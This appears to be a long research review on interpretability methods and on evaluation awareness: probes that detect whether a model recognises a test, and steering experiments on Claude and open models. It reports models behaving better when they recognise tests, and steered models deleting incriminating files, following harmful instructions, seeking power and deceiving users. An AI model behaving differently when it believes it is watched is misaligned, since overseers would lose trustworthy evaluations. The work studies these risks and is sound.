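On the "he" or "she" task, distance from natural activations did worse than chance at identifying successes that relied on planted pathways, for every model and type of pathway. Those successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking edit change the answer, whereas the normal mechanism often needs a larger one.

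Clamping scores high partly because of how the benchmark defines the right answer. Liu and Chen defined it by switching off the new units, and clamping does almost the same thing because those units' natural value is always zero. The cases where every neuron stays in range are a harder test. On these, clamping alone scored no higher than 0.70 in the three larger models. The variant usually did better, but it scored 0.48 for Qwen on the "he" or "she" task.

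When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task got most of their effect from those pathways. The share was only 0.2% to 7% for GPT-2 on "is" or "are", where the model's own signal was strong. A high success rate for DAS is therefore weak evidence about the model's normal mechanism if an easier hidden pathway exists.

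In GPT-2, penalising unusual later activations during distributed alignment search (DAS) reduced the share of "he" or "she" successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. DAS's success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when the researchers also barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal, at least 92% of its remaining successes relied on planted pathways despite the penalty.

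### Evidence from unmodified models

Liu and Chen also ran the clamping test on the four models without planted pathways. They counted an intervention as suspicious if clamping removed more than a typical natural preference. For ordinary patching, mean-difference patching and DAS, no more than 0.8% of successful interventions were suspicious in any model and task.

They then kept DAS from using either the direction it had originally found or the direction in which natural activations vary most. In Pythia-6.9B, this restricted search still succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, and none of these successes was suspicious. The model's genuine signal may extend beyond the excluded directions.

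The result was different for Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of the restricted search's 154 successes on "is" or "are" were suspicious, as were 10 of its 71 successes on "he" or "she". All the suspicious cases occurred at the last token, where ordinary and mean-difference patching produced none. They involved normally active neurons pushed outside their usual range rather than silent ones. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism, and later layers may compensate for the clamping and distort the measurement.

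The low rates elsewhere don't rule out hidden pathways. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80% to 94% of the successes that used the wrong mechanism when neurons left their usual range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within it. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it could miss pathways through attention or other tokens.

### What other safeguards rule out

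Software can flag edits that move activations too far from natural ones. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a library for analysing reward models, which score other models' answers. The library measures how far edits move activations using Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction, and labels distant edits with large effects as pernicious. In Liu and Chen's benchmark, the average AUROC of this distance for detecting edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism ranged from 0.28 to 0.82. Warnings are worth investigating, but their absence is only weak evidence that an edit worked through the right mechanism.

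Grant and colleagues trained DAS to keep patched activations close to natural ones that encode the intended values. A small penalty reduced the distance between patched and natural activations without lowering DAS's accuracy. In simulations, alignments that stayed closer to natural activations also worked better on new classes. But the researchers warn that hidden pathways may remain even after the distance is reduced.

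#### Resampled and optimal values

Resampling replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another input. This avoids values the component never takes, such as an artificial zero, but it can still create unnatural combinations with other components. The replacement can also supply false information instead of just removing the true information.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects deletion and spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component with the constant that changes the model's output least:

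a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(f_a(X), f(X))],

where f is the original model, f_a is the model with the component set to a, and L is the loss. They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average. Since every constant removes all the component's information about the input, any extra damage from another constant must come from spoofing.

In tests on GPT-2 small with sentences like the one about Mary and John, optimal ablation of the median component did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation. Most of the damage from the other three methods therefore did not come from losing the component's information.

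Models A, B and C from the earlier examples show what remains after this correction. Model A ignores X2, B averages X1 and X2, and C switches from X1 to X2 only when the two differ by more than 2. The best constant for X2 is zero in models B and C, and any constant works for A. The scores are mean squared changes in output:

| Model | X2 from another case | Best constant for X2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
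| B | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 1.14 | 0.26 |

Using the best constant greatly reduces model C's score, but C still looks as reliant on X2 as B is, even though C outputs X2 in only about eight real cases per million. With X2 fixed at zero, the features differ by more than 2 in about 5% of cases. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation does not remove all spoofing and may activate mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task.

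#### Random directions, doses and coherent output

Comparing an edit with edits of the same size in random directions rules out general damage as the explanation for its effect. But this is a weak control for DAS, which selects a direction because it changes the answer. A fairer control repeats the whole search in a setting where a genuine result is impossible. Makelov and colleagues did this by replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, and the search still found a direction that changed the answer.

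A dose-response curve shows how the output changes as the edit gets stronger. It can reveal effects that appear only at strengths far beyond natural variation. This matters because some experiments multiply features by up to 15, as Grant and colleagues note. In their worked example, the hidden unit starts responding only after two-thirds of the full edit, while the normal unit responds from the start. But the curve can miss a misleading direction. In Makelov and colleagues' simple network, such a direction gives a straight line, with half the patch moving the output halfway from 1 to 5. A threshold also doesn't prove that a pathway is hidden, because ordinary units have thresholds too.

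Checking that the output stays coherent rules out another kind of damage, in which the model stops producing sensible answers, but it can't distinguish a normal mechanism from a hidden one that gives the same answer. Every wrong-mechanism success in Liu and Chen's benchmark passed this check, in that the model preferred the intended word. Testing the same edit in other contexts is more informative because it may expose side effects like the unexpected switch to class C.

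### How far the comparison with permuted inputs goes

Both kinds of test can put a model in situations that training did not prepare it for, so the resulting importance score may reflect behaviour that never occurs in use. With tabular data, the usual remedy is to redraw a feature's value conditional on the other features, but this works less well for activations. Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, so redrawing it conditional on them would hardly change it, just as redrawing a near-duplicate column in a table hardly changes that column.

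Almost any edit to a single neuron produces an unnatural combination of activations, so being off-distribution isn't enough to discredit a result. It becomes a problem when later layers respond to the unnatural part. An edit can also stay within the natural distribution and still mislead, by making the model process one input as if it were another.

The two problems also have different implications for deployment. A clerk's mistake can put an impossible combination into a table, so an auditor may need to know how the model responds to it. A network's activations come only from its inputs unless someone edits them, so a pathway that no input can activate doesn't affect an unedited model. But it is hard to show that no input can activate a pathway. Liu and Chen checked that their pathways were inactive on the benchmark prompts, but those prompts all followed a few templates, and other text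 might still activate the pathways.

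## Do probes for test awareness detect awareness or the format of the prompt?

Test awareness, also called evaluation awareness, is a model's representation that someone is evaluating it. Probes can often separate test prompts from real requests, but the two usually differ in format as well as purpose. Most published results therefore can't show whether a probe detects awareness or only the prompt's format.

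### Why auditors use probes

Developers rely on tests to predict how a model will behave with users, but a model that recognises a test could behave better there than elsewhere. The easiest sign to detect is verbalised awareness, where the model states that it is in a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found signs of awareness in GPT-5.2 roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case where an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model verbalised awareness so often.

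A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tracks verbalised awareness but warns that its absence isn't evidence that the model is unaware. Asking the model doesn't solve the problem because, as *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) points out, a question such as "Does this look like a test?" itself suggests a test. A probe avoids this because it needs only the activations from the original prompt.

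Auditors usually build the probe from a difference in average activations, which is simpler than training a classifier. They write pairs of prompts, with one version suggesting a test and the other suggesting ordinary use (deployment). At each layer, they subtract the average deployment activation from the average test activation and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, v, of the kind used for steering. A new prompt's score is h · v, where h is its activation at the last token or the average over all tokens.

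The AUROC here is the probability that a random test prompt scores higher than a random real request. A probe with an AUROC of 0.3 therefore separates the prompts as well as one with 0.7, but it usually gives the real request the higher score.

### A probe for Llama-3.3-70B

Nguyen and colleagues built a probe from each of six sets of pairs at each of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, 480 in total. Their preferred set had 203 questions, and most asked directly whether the model was in an evaluation. The two members of each pair differed only in the answer, such as "yes" or "no".

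The probes were scored on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half from tests and half from deployment. At the best layer for each set, the AUROC ranged from 0.642 to 0.829. The highest score came from a probe built with part of SAD. The preferred probe scored 0.816 at layer 23, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters.

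Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had learned a meaningful feature. But they chose its layer using the same dataset and made no such choice for the random directions. Prompts can also look different in ways other than length and special characters. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, describes SAD's test items as synthetic multiple-choice questions and its deployment items as real user requests, and finds that surface form alone largely separates them.

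The preferred probe also worked on several other datasets, but these compared benchmark questions with ordinary requests or instructions, so the two groups of prompts still looked different. On four sets of prompts designed to test deception, it classified between 37% and 100% of each set as tests. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that prompts classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and that the misclassified deployment prompts included maths questions resembling benchmark problems.

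### Separating purpose from format

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, a paper presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference, Devbunova (2026) varied the purpose of prompts (test or deployment) separately from their format. The test prompts were either structured questions from three standard benchmarks or opening lines from MuTual, a dataset for testing dialogue reasoning. The deployment prompts were real requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, either unchanged or rewritten by a language model as benchmark questions.

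The standard probe learned only from benchmark questions and ordinary requests, as in earlier work. Devbunova matched these two groups in length, with 1,076 prompts in each. A "paired" probe learned from all four groups. Both were linear classifiers trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations at the last token. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests at layer 24:

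| Prompts | Purpose | Format | Standard probe (%) | Paired probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | Structured | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines of dialogues | Test | Free-form | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User requests | Deployment | Free-form | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rewritten user requests | Deployment | Structured | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe was almost always right on the two groups it was trained on and almost always wrong on the other two. If the four groups were the same size, its overall accuracy would be about 51%. Rewriting requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than formality. Results were similar at every layer Devbunova reported.

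This is strong evidence that the standard probe tracks format, but weaker evidence about awareness, because the labels record where a prompt came from rather than whether the model believes it is a test. A single line of everyday dialogue from a test may give the model no reason to recognise it as one. A model could also reasonably mistake a user's request for a test if it is written as a multiple-choice question. A probe that measured the model's belief perfectly might therefore be marked wrong on the same prompts as the standard probe.

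The paired probe's success is similarly limited because its training and test prompts came from the same sources. It could have learned to recognise MuTual dialogues instead of anything that tests have in common. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as tests. Devbunova claims only that standard probes fail to isolate test awareness, not that models lack it.

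### Probes on other open models

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, applied Nguyen and colleagues' method to 35 open models. On SAD, the AUROC at each model's best layer ranged from 0.595 to 0.860. The average over all layers ranged from 0.46 to 0.66 and was usually close to 0.5. Nayan and colleagues take a large gap between the two to mean that the signal is confined to certain layers. But the average can also be near 0.5 because the probe ranks prompts correctly at some layers and backwards at others.

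They also tested probes for ten Gemma models on Devbunova's four groups. The probes had been trained on separate pairs, so this tested whether they transferred to new types of prompt. At the best layers, the probes had AUROCs between 0.631 and 0.752. A probe that responded only to format would score about 0.5 if the groups were balanced, so these results suggest that the probes detect something besides format.

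But the best layer was the same as on SAD for only two of the ten models. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model trained to follow instructions, it was layer 16 on SAD and layer 47 here. An auditor who chose the layer on SAD would therefore usually have missed the best probe here. The average over layers was again close to chance, at 0.46 to 0.60.

Nayan and colleagues found that the probes still worked after they rewrote the SAD prompts, which is another reason to think the signal is more than format. One rewrite added instructions to answer in a fixed data format, and two others began with a statement that the assistant was "undergoing testing". On average, these rewrites changed the AUROC for the ten Gemma models by only 0.004 to 0.021. In one of these models, a trained linear classifier kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten prompts, even as the model's own accuracy at identifying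 tests fell from 57.5% to 33.8%.

These rewrites are a weak test of the format explanation because they added the same text to test and deployment prompts, leaving the original differences in layout for a probe to use. Telling the model that every prompt is a test should, if anything, make its beliefs about the two groups more alike. The probes separated the groups just as well, which is a reason to doubt that they were detecting this belief.

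Across models, the probe results also had a rank correlation of only −0.11 with how well the models identified tests when asked, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The models' answers often followed format too. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts but 0.508 on the four groups that separated purpose from format.

Heidari and colleagues controlled the training pairs more tightly, using 16 pairs that were matched in style, length and topic and differed only in whether the wording indicated a real user or an evaluator. They built probes for six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters and tested them on prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and WildChat, a collection of real user requests. In every model, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7, while random directions stayed close to 0.5 at every layer.

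This shows that a direction learned from a few explicit statements can carry over to prompts without them. Heidari and colleagues argue that the matched pairs make surface features an unlikely explanation. However, matching limits only the differences within each pair. Other properties of text may also vary along the resulting direction, and the MASK and WildChat prompts still differed in topic, style and length.

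In one of the six models, Nemotron3-49B, the probe transferred poorly. At the last token, it worked only in the earliest layers. When the researchers averaged over all tokens, the middle layers separated MASK from WildChat with an AUROC of about 0.3. A threshold set on two other benchmarks gave below-chance accuracy on MASK because the direction of the difference had reversed. An auditor using that probe would have tended to mistake the honesty tests for real requests and vice versa.

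The probe's score was also a poor predictor of which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. Across all six models and all layers, its correlation with another model's rating of verbalised awareness was below 0.19 in absolute value, about the same as for random directions. At least 93.9% of each model's responses were rated as showing no verbalised awareness, which makes a strong correlation harder to find.

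### Model size and the layer where the signal peaks

If larger models were reliably more test-aware, developers could expect the problem to grow. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that test awareness increased with size across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They measured how far the probe's AUROC at the best layer was from 0.5 in either direction, so a probe that ranked every prompt backwards would get the highest possible score. They left Qwen models out of the main analysis because these didn't follow the trend and might have seen evaluation data during training. One model's result also varied substantially with the template used to format its conversations.

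In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested 11 models from three families, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5, and found no such trend. All the models had the same training pairs, test prompts and scoring method. The table shows the two families with at least three sizes. Depth is the position of the best layer, from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end.

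| Model | Parameters (billions) | AUROC at best layer | Depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 0.30 |

As model size increases, the AUROC rises and falls in Qwen but only falls in Gemma. The best layer tends to be late in the smaller models and early in the larger ones. Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the SAD prompts, but tested the probes only on SAD, so the study doesn't show whether the probes transfer to new types of prompt.

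Manek suggests that larger models may represent the difference between testing and deployment more abstractly, which would make it available in earlier layers. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a simpler explanation is that the probe detects vocabulary or formatting. The probe seems to work best at an unrounded depth of 0.021, or 1/48, which by the paper's numbering is the first of the model's 48 layers. Manek recorded the activations entering each layer, and those entering the first layer represent each token separately. Their average can reflect which words and symbols a prompt contains, but not what they mean together. Later layers might still represent test awareness.

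Noël explains how studies using nearly the same method could disagree about how probe scores change with model size. The method requires prompts that suggest a test or deployment, but it doesn't specify their wording. Noël wrote six versions of each and tried all 36 pairs around the same task text. For four Qwen 2.5 models, the correlation between model size and probe score was +0.94 with one pair and −0.82 with another that differed only in the deployment wording. The correlation was positive for 21 of the 36 pairs and negative for the other 15.

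Four models are too few for a precise correlation, but the trends were not just noise from the choice of test prompts. When Noël split those prompts in half, each wording gave similar trends on both halves. In two other model families, the correlation was also positive for some wordings and negative for others. Overall, consistent differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. Differences in how models responded to particular wordings accounted for much more. Averaging over many wordings would therefore make comparisons between models considerably more reliable, while adding test prompts would barely help.

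Noël's criticism applies to the measurement and leaves open whether models represent being tested. But it means that a trend found with only one wording, whether rising or falling, is not good evidence of how test awareness changes with model size.

### What a probe must pass

Before calling a probe's reading test awareness, an auditor should check that the probe separates tests from real requests when both come in structured and free-form versions. The prompts should come from sources not used to build the probe or choose its layer. *Latent Undertow* (2026) describes a suitable procedure for probes in general, which is to hold out each of 29 datasets in turn, retrain on the others, and test on the held-out dataset with a fixed threshold. Fixing the threshold and the direction in advance would expose a reversal like Nemotron's, which would count as a success if the probe were scored by distance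 from 0.5.

The probe should also clearly outperform a classifier that sees only surface features, such as answer options and punctuation. It is also useful to compare the probe with directions that contain no information about evaluation, selecting the best layer for both in the same way. Noël found that such directions could reproduce a substantial part of the published scores. The result should hold across many wordings of the training pairs, and the auditor should report the score for each wording.

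Even then, the labels have to reflect what a model could work out from the prompt. If a test is indistinguishable from a real request, a probe for awareness should give both the same score. One way to check the probe is to add a credible clue that the prompt is a test, without changing the layout, and separately add an unrelated sentence of the same length. The clue should raise the score more than the unrelated sentence does, in both structured and free-form prompts.

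A probe that passed all these checks would show that information about being tested can be decoded from the model's activations, though the model might not act on it. For example, a model could recognise that a request for help with a weapon is a test and refuse, but it might have refused a real user too. To find out, an auditor would have to change whether the model recognises the test and see whether it still refuses.

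## Do models change their behaviour because they recognise a test?

Some models change their behaviour on some tests because they recognise the test. When researchers suppressed test awareness, several models misbehaved more often or refused fewer harmful requests. Other models misbehaved less often or refused more, and many of the behaviours the researchers measured did not change.

Researchers intervene on test awareness in two ways. They can steer a model's activations, which may affect awareness whether or not the model verbalises it. They can also insert or remove sentences about testing in the model's written reasoning, which directly changes only verbalised awareness. A result for one kind of awareness may not hold for the other, because a model may act on awareness it never verbalises, and what it writes about testing may not affect its behaviour.

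### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an early experiment of this kind on a commercial model. The main test used 100 "honeypot" prompts, which give a model a tempting chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The unsteered model verbalised awareness of being tested on over 80% of the prompts and never took a misaligned (harmful or deceptive) action.

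The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent test awareness. Ten were components from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences in activations between paired prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described the assistant as being tested and the second described it as having a conversation. The researchers steered against each direction at every token. They adjusted the strength by hand to get a visible effect without making the output incoherent, and excluded garbled responses.

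Steering against any of the 14 directions reduced verbalised awareness. Some directions also produced misaligned actions, but the rate depended on the test:

| Test | Verbalised awareness, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Highest rate when steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

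On the honeypots, most directions gave a misaligned-action rate of either 0% or 1% to 5%. Zero misaligned actions in 100 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so the lowest of these rates may not be real increases. The highest are harder to attribute to chance. Ten random autoencoder components of the same size produced no misaligned actions in roughly 1,000 responses and reduced verbalised awareness by less, so general damage from steering probably doesn't explain the autoencoder results. The control is weaker for the four directions from paired prompts, because Anthropic scaled those differently and their sizes varied.

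Even the highest honeypot rate was below that of the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, which was about 11%. On research sabotage, Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of cases, while the steered Sonnet 4.5 did so in one or a few of 50. Anthropic concluded that test awareness accounted for some, but not all, of the newer model's good behaviour.

An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 from the same training run was more sensitive to steering. Steering against almost any of the directions eliminated its verbalised awareness, and its rate of misaligned actions on the honeypots sometimes rose above Sonnet 4's. Later training therefore seems to have improved the model in ways that did not depend on recognising tests.

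The researchers also steered the final model during 50 longer conversations, in which another model invented scenarios and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Steering along two directions increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were well outside the range for random components. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful goals of its own. In one scenario, it trained a system on personal data marked "do not use", while acknowledging that this broke the rules.

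Some of these effects may involve unverbalised awareness. In one honeypot, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. When the researchers steered it against the "testing" direction, it deleted them. However, the steered model gave no reasoning about the deletion, which is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may simply have impaired its reasoning.

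Because steering can work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, the researchers also looked for a link between test awareness and misalignment in unsteered responses. They took 1,000 honeypot responses from the earlier version and measured the activity of four autoencoder components related to test awareness. Among responses that didn't verbalise awareness, this activity predicted misalignment slightly better than chance. The components explained little of the variation between responses, so the result supports only a small role for unverbalised awareness in normal behaviour.

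### Steering Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a similar experiment with better-matched controls. The researchers used four directions from paired prompts. They made the control directions from pairs with similar sentence structure but no connection to testing, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. They steered all layers at once, at a tenth of the average size of the middle layer's activations, which was about the strongest steering that didn't produce unusual output.

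Only one direction, the contrast between testing and conversation, caused a moderate increase in misaligned behaviour. It also reduced verbalised awareness. The other three directions and the controls had much smaller effects. The results for the testing direction varied by behaviour:

| Behaviour | Result of steering |
|---|---|
| Helping a user with harmful requests | Clear increase |
| Following harmful system prompts | Clear increase |
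| Seeking power or self-preservation | Smaller increase |
| Deceiving users without being asked to | Smaller increase |
| Research sabotage, framing someone for crimes, blackmail | Stayed near zero |
| Misleading users when told to | Stayed near zero |
| Flattering or agreeing with users too readily | Stayed near zero |
| Accuracy on practical biology questions | No significant change |

In the conversations run by an automated auditor, the steered model misbehaved more than unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but less than unsteered Sonnet 4.5.

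The results near zero are encouraging, but they don't show how Opus 4.6 would behave if it did not recognise the tests at all. Anthropic checked whether the model still recognised the blackmail test by using an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. The oracle described the activations at 50 random tokens from each response, and Anthropic counted the response as aware if any description mentioned an evaluation. Steering nearly eliminated verbalised awareness, but unverbalised awareness remained fairly common. The model may therefore have avoided blackmail partly because it still recognised the test.

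The oracle's absolute rates are uncertain because a response counts as aware if the oracle mentions an evaluation for any one of 50 tokens. If false mentions occurred independently on 2% of tokens, about 64% of unaware responses (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) would count as aware. Comparing steered with unsteered responses is more reliable, because both would contain such errors.

Anthropic has released several newer models since Opus 4.6, so neither set of rates describes its current models.

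### Recognising a test or recognising misuse

Steering made Opus 4.6 more willing to help with harmful requests, so it may also be more willing in ordinary use, where fewer requests look like tests. Alternatively, Anthropic suggests that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse. A contrived story about why someone needs dangerous information is suspicious whether it comes from an evaluator or a criminal. If real attempts at misuse also trigger this suspicion, the model would refuse them too.

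Both readings predict the same steering result, because steering removes the suspicion in either case. They make different predictions about how the unsteered model responds to a real harmful request. An auditor could test these by sending the model a contrived and a realistic version of the same harmful request. If the model refuses only the contrived version, its test results overstate its safety. If it refuses both, and the "testing" direction is active in both, that direction probably represents a broader suspicion.

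In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that mentioning a test and refusing are mixed together inside an open model, QwQ-32B. They compared each neuron's activation in sentences where the model mentioned a test with its activation in the rest of the same reasoning. They then fixed each of the neurons with the largest differences at its average activation outside those sentences.

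Verbalised awareness ranged from 12.6% to 51.8% across four models, QwQ-32B and three versions of OLMo 3. Editing 5,000 neurons cut it to at most 1.4% in each, while editing 5,000 random neurons had little effect. In QwQ-32B, the edits also reduced refusals of harmful requests. But on one benchmark, editing only 1,000 neurons cut verbalised awareness considerably while refusals stayed close to their original rate. The model could evidently keep refusing without stating that it was in a test.

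Editing 30,000 neurons also lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4% on questions where the model never mentioned a test, with or without the edit. A loss of such mentions therefore can't explain any of this fall. Editing random neurons instead lowered the rate to 54.5%, so general disruption may explain about a fifth of it.

To find out what did explain it, Feng and colleagues used a refusal direction, the average difference in activations between requests the model refuses and requests it answers. They compared three refusal rates:

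- R₀, with no edit
- R₁, with the neurons edited
- R₂, with the neurons edited but their original contribution along the refusal direction preserved

The total change then splits into two parts:

R₁ − R₀ = (R₂ − R₀) + (R₁ − R₂).

The last term is the effect of changing what the neurons contribute to the refusal direction. The researchers divided the other term according to whether the unedited reasoning had mentioned a test. On 440 questions, with three responses to each, the shares were:

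| Possible cause of the fall in refusals | Share of the fall |
|---|---|
| Loss of statements about tests | 4–10% |
| Loss of the neurons' contribution to the refusal direction | 48–57% |
| Lower unverbalised awareness and other internal changes | 39–47% |

The ranges cover edits of different sizes. The estimates for lost statements are statistically indistinguishable from zero. They are also upper limits, because the edit may have weakened unverbalised awareness in the same responses. The figure for the refusal direction depends on how researchers measure it, and using a single layer's direction gave 35% and 55% instead.

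About half the fall therefore came through a direct connection between these neurons and refusal. Whether this counts as acting on test awareness depends on what normally activates the neurons. If recognising a test activates them, recognition contributes to refusal. If noticing danger activates them too, the edit also removes a response to danger that has nothing to do with tests. The words the neurons promote suggest a mixture of the two. One neuron promotes "test" and "testing", another "refuse" and "avoid", and a third "probe", "test" and "careful".

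The evidence that the edit reduced unverbalised awareness is weaker. Before the model had written any reasoning, editing 30,000 selected neurons lowered a test-awareness probe's score by 1.98, but editing random ones lowered it by 1.07. General disruption could explain more than half of the drop, and it is uncertain whether this kind of probe measures awareness.

### Models that move in opposite directions

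Test awareness doesn't have to make a model more cautious. A model that thinks a harmful task is only an exercise might carry it out because nothing is at stake, or because it expects the examiner to reward obedience. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that when Abdelnabi and Salem steered test awareness in 2025, the size and direction of the effect varied between models. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that each of three models carried out when the prompt presented them as real:

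| Model | Unsteered | Steered towards awareness | Steered away from awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 36.2 | 56.3 | 28.8 |
| Distill-Qwen | 12.0 | 27.5 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3 | 20.1 | 22.2 | 41.8 |

Steering the models away from test awareness made QwQ and Distill-Qwen carry out fewer harmful tasks, but it doubled the rate for Qwen3. The rates were higher when the prompt presented the tasks as hypothetical, but the pattern was the same.

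Steering away from awareness raised the rate by only 3.9 points on average across the three models, because falls of 7.4 and 2.6 points in two models partly offset a rise of 21.7 points in Qwen3. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that test awareness hardly matters, when it may matter a good deal in each model but in different ways.

Qwen3's results also don't fit a simple account in which awareness restrains the model, because steering towards awareness slightly raised its rate instead of lowering it. The rise may be chance, or steering in either direction may disrupt whatever makes Qwen3 refuse.

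QwQ's results are also hard to reconcile with those of Feng and colleagues. Steering QwQ away from awareness made it carry out fewer harmful tasks, but suppressing its test-awareness neurons made it refuse fewer harmful requests. The two measures aren't exact opposites, since a model can fail at a task without refusing it. The experiments also used different prompts, and each edit probably changed something besides awareness. Feng and colleagues found, for instance, that steering with a direction from paired prompts reduced refusals in QwQ-32B but barely reduced verbalised awareness on one of their benchmarks. A steering result is therefore evidence about the effect of a particular edit, and attributing that effect to awareness requires further checks.

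In other experiments, Heidari and colleagues steered four open models while they answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark. Another model rated each response from 0 to 3 for verbalised awareness of being tested. Steering towards awareness raised the average rating by up to about 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The results for Qwen3-32B were erratic, partly because it returned empty responses at some settings. Steering away from awareness did not consistently lower the ratings, which were already close to zero.

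Nayan and colleagues also found that steering a 32-billion-parameter model increased its verbalised awareness two- to threefold. These results show that the directions can influence what a model writes about tests, but not whether the models became more or less honest, because a model can mention a test and then answer as it would have anyway.

### Inserting and removing statements about tests

Editing the written reasoning tests more directly whether verbalised awareness matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* summarises work by Knecht and colleagues from May 2026, which found at most small effects on open models' answers. That work covered eight reasoning models and four benchmarks of 500 items each, on safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions.

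The researchers made three comparisons:

- **Insertion.** They added a sentence about being evaluated to reasoning that had none, and let the model continue from there. In a control, they inserted a sentence in which the model reflected on its own thinking but did not mention evaluation.
- **Removal.** They cut the reasoning just before the first mention of an evaluation and regenerated the rest until it contained no such mention. In the control, they cut it just after the mention.
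- **Natural variation.** They ran each prompt ten times and compared responses that happened to mention an evaluation with those that did not.

They measured the difference between two sets of answers with Cohen's ω. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of answer i with and without the statement, then

ω = √(Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / qᵢ).

By convention, an effect size of 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium. Inserting a statement roughly a third of the way through the reasoning had an effect of at most 0.06 on any benchmark, averaged over the models, and removing one had an effect of at most 0.12. In the natural comparison, no type of answer changed by more than 3.7 percentage points. Results on the alignment benchmark barely changed for any model in any comparison.

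Inserting the statement at the very start had a larger effect, moving political answers 11.3 points towards refusing to take a side. The ω was 0.27, compared with 0.01 on the same benchmark when the statement came later. The researchers suggest that models settle on an answer early and mention the evaluation afterwards, so the statement reflects the answer instead of causing it.

The timing also fits another explanation. A model that already represents the prompt as a test may gain no information from a sentence to that effect. The sentence and the activations would then carry the same information, like the two copies of the warning signal in the fraud detector, and changing only the sentence would have little effect. The removal experiment gives this some support, because models often wrote a new statement about testing after the researchers cut the old one, and many attempts reached the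 limit of 20 without producing reasoning free of such statements. The small effects are therefore good evidence that the sentences themselves seldom change these models' answers, but weak evidence about unverbalised awareness.

Averaging also hid large effects in particular models. On political questions, inserted statements moved GPT-OSS-120b towards left-leaning answers by 26.1 points, while other models that changed became less willing to take a side. Most of the effect on safety came from Qwen3-32b. The reported effects within individual models were usually small too, so the weak average is only partly due to effects cancelling out.

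A small ω can still matter when unsafe answers are rare. If 5% of a model's answers are unsafe, an ω of 0.06 could mean that the share rises to about 6.3%, an increase of about a quarter.

### Why a study of Kimi K2.5 disagreed

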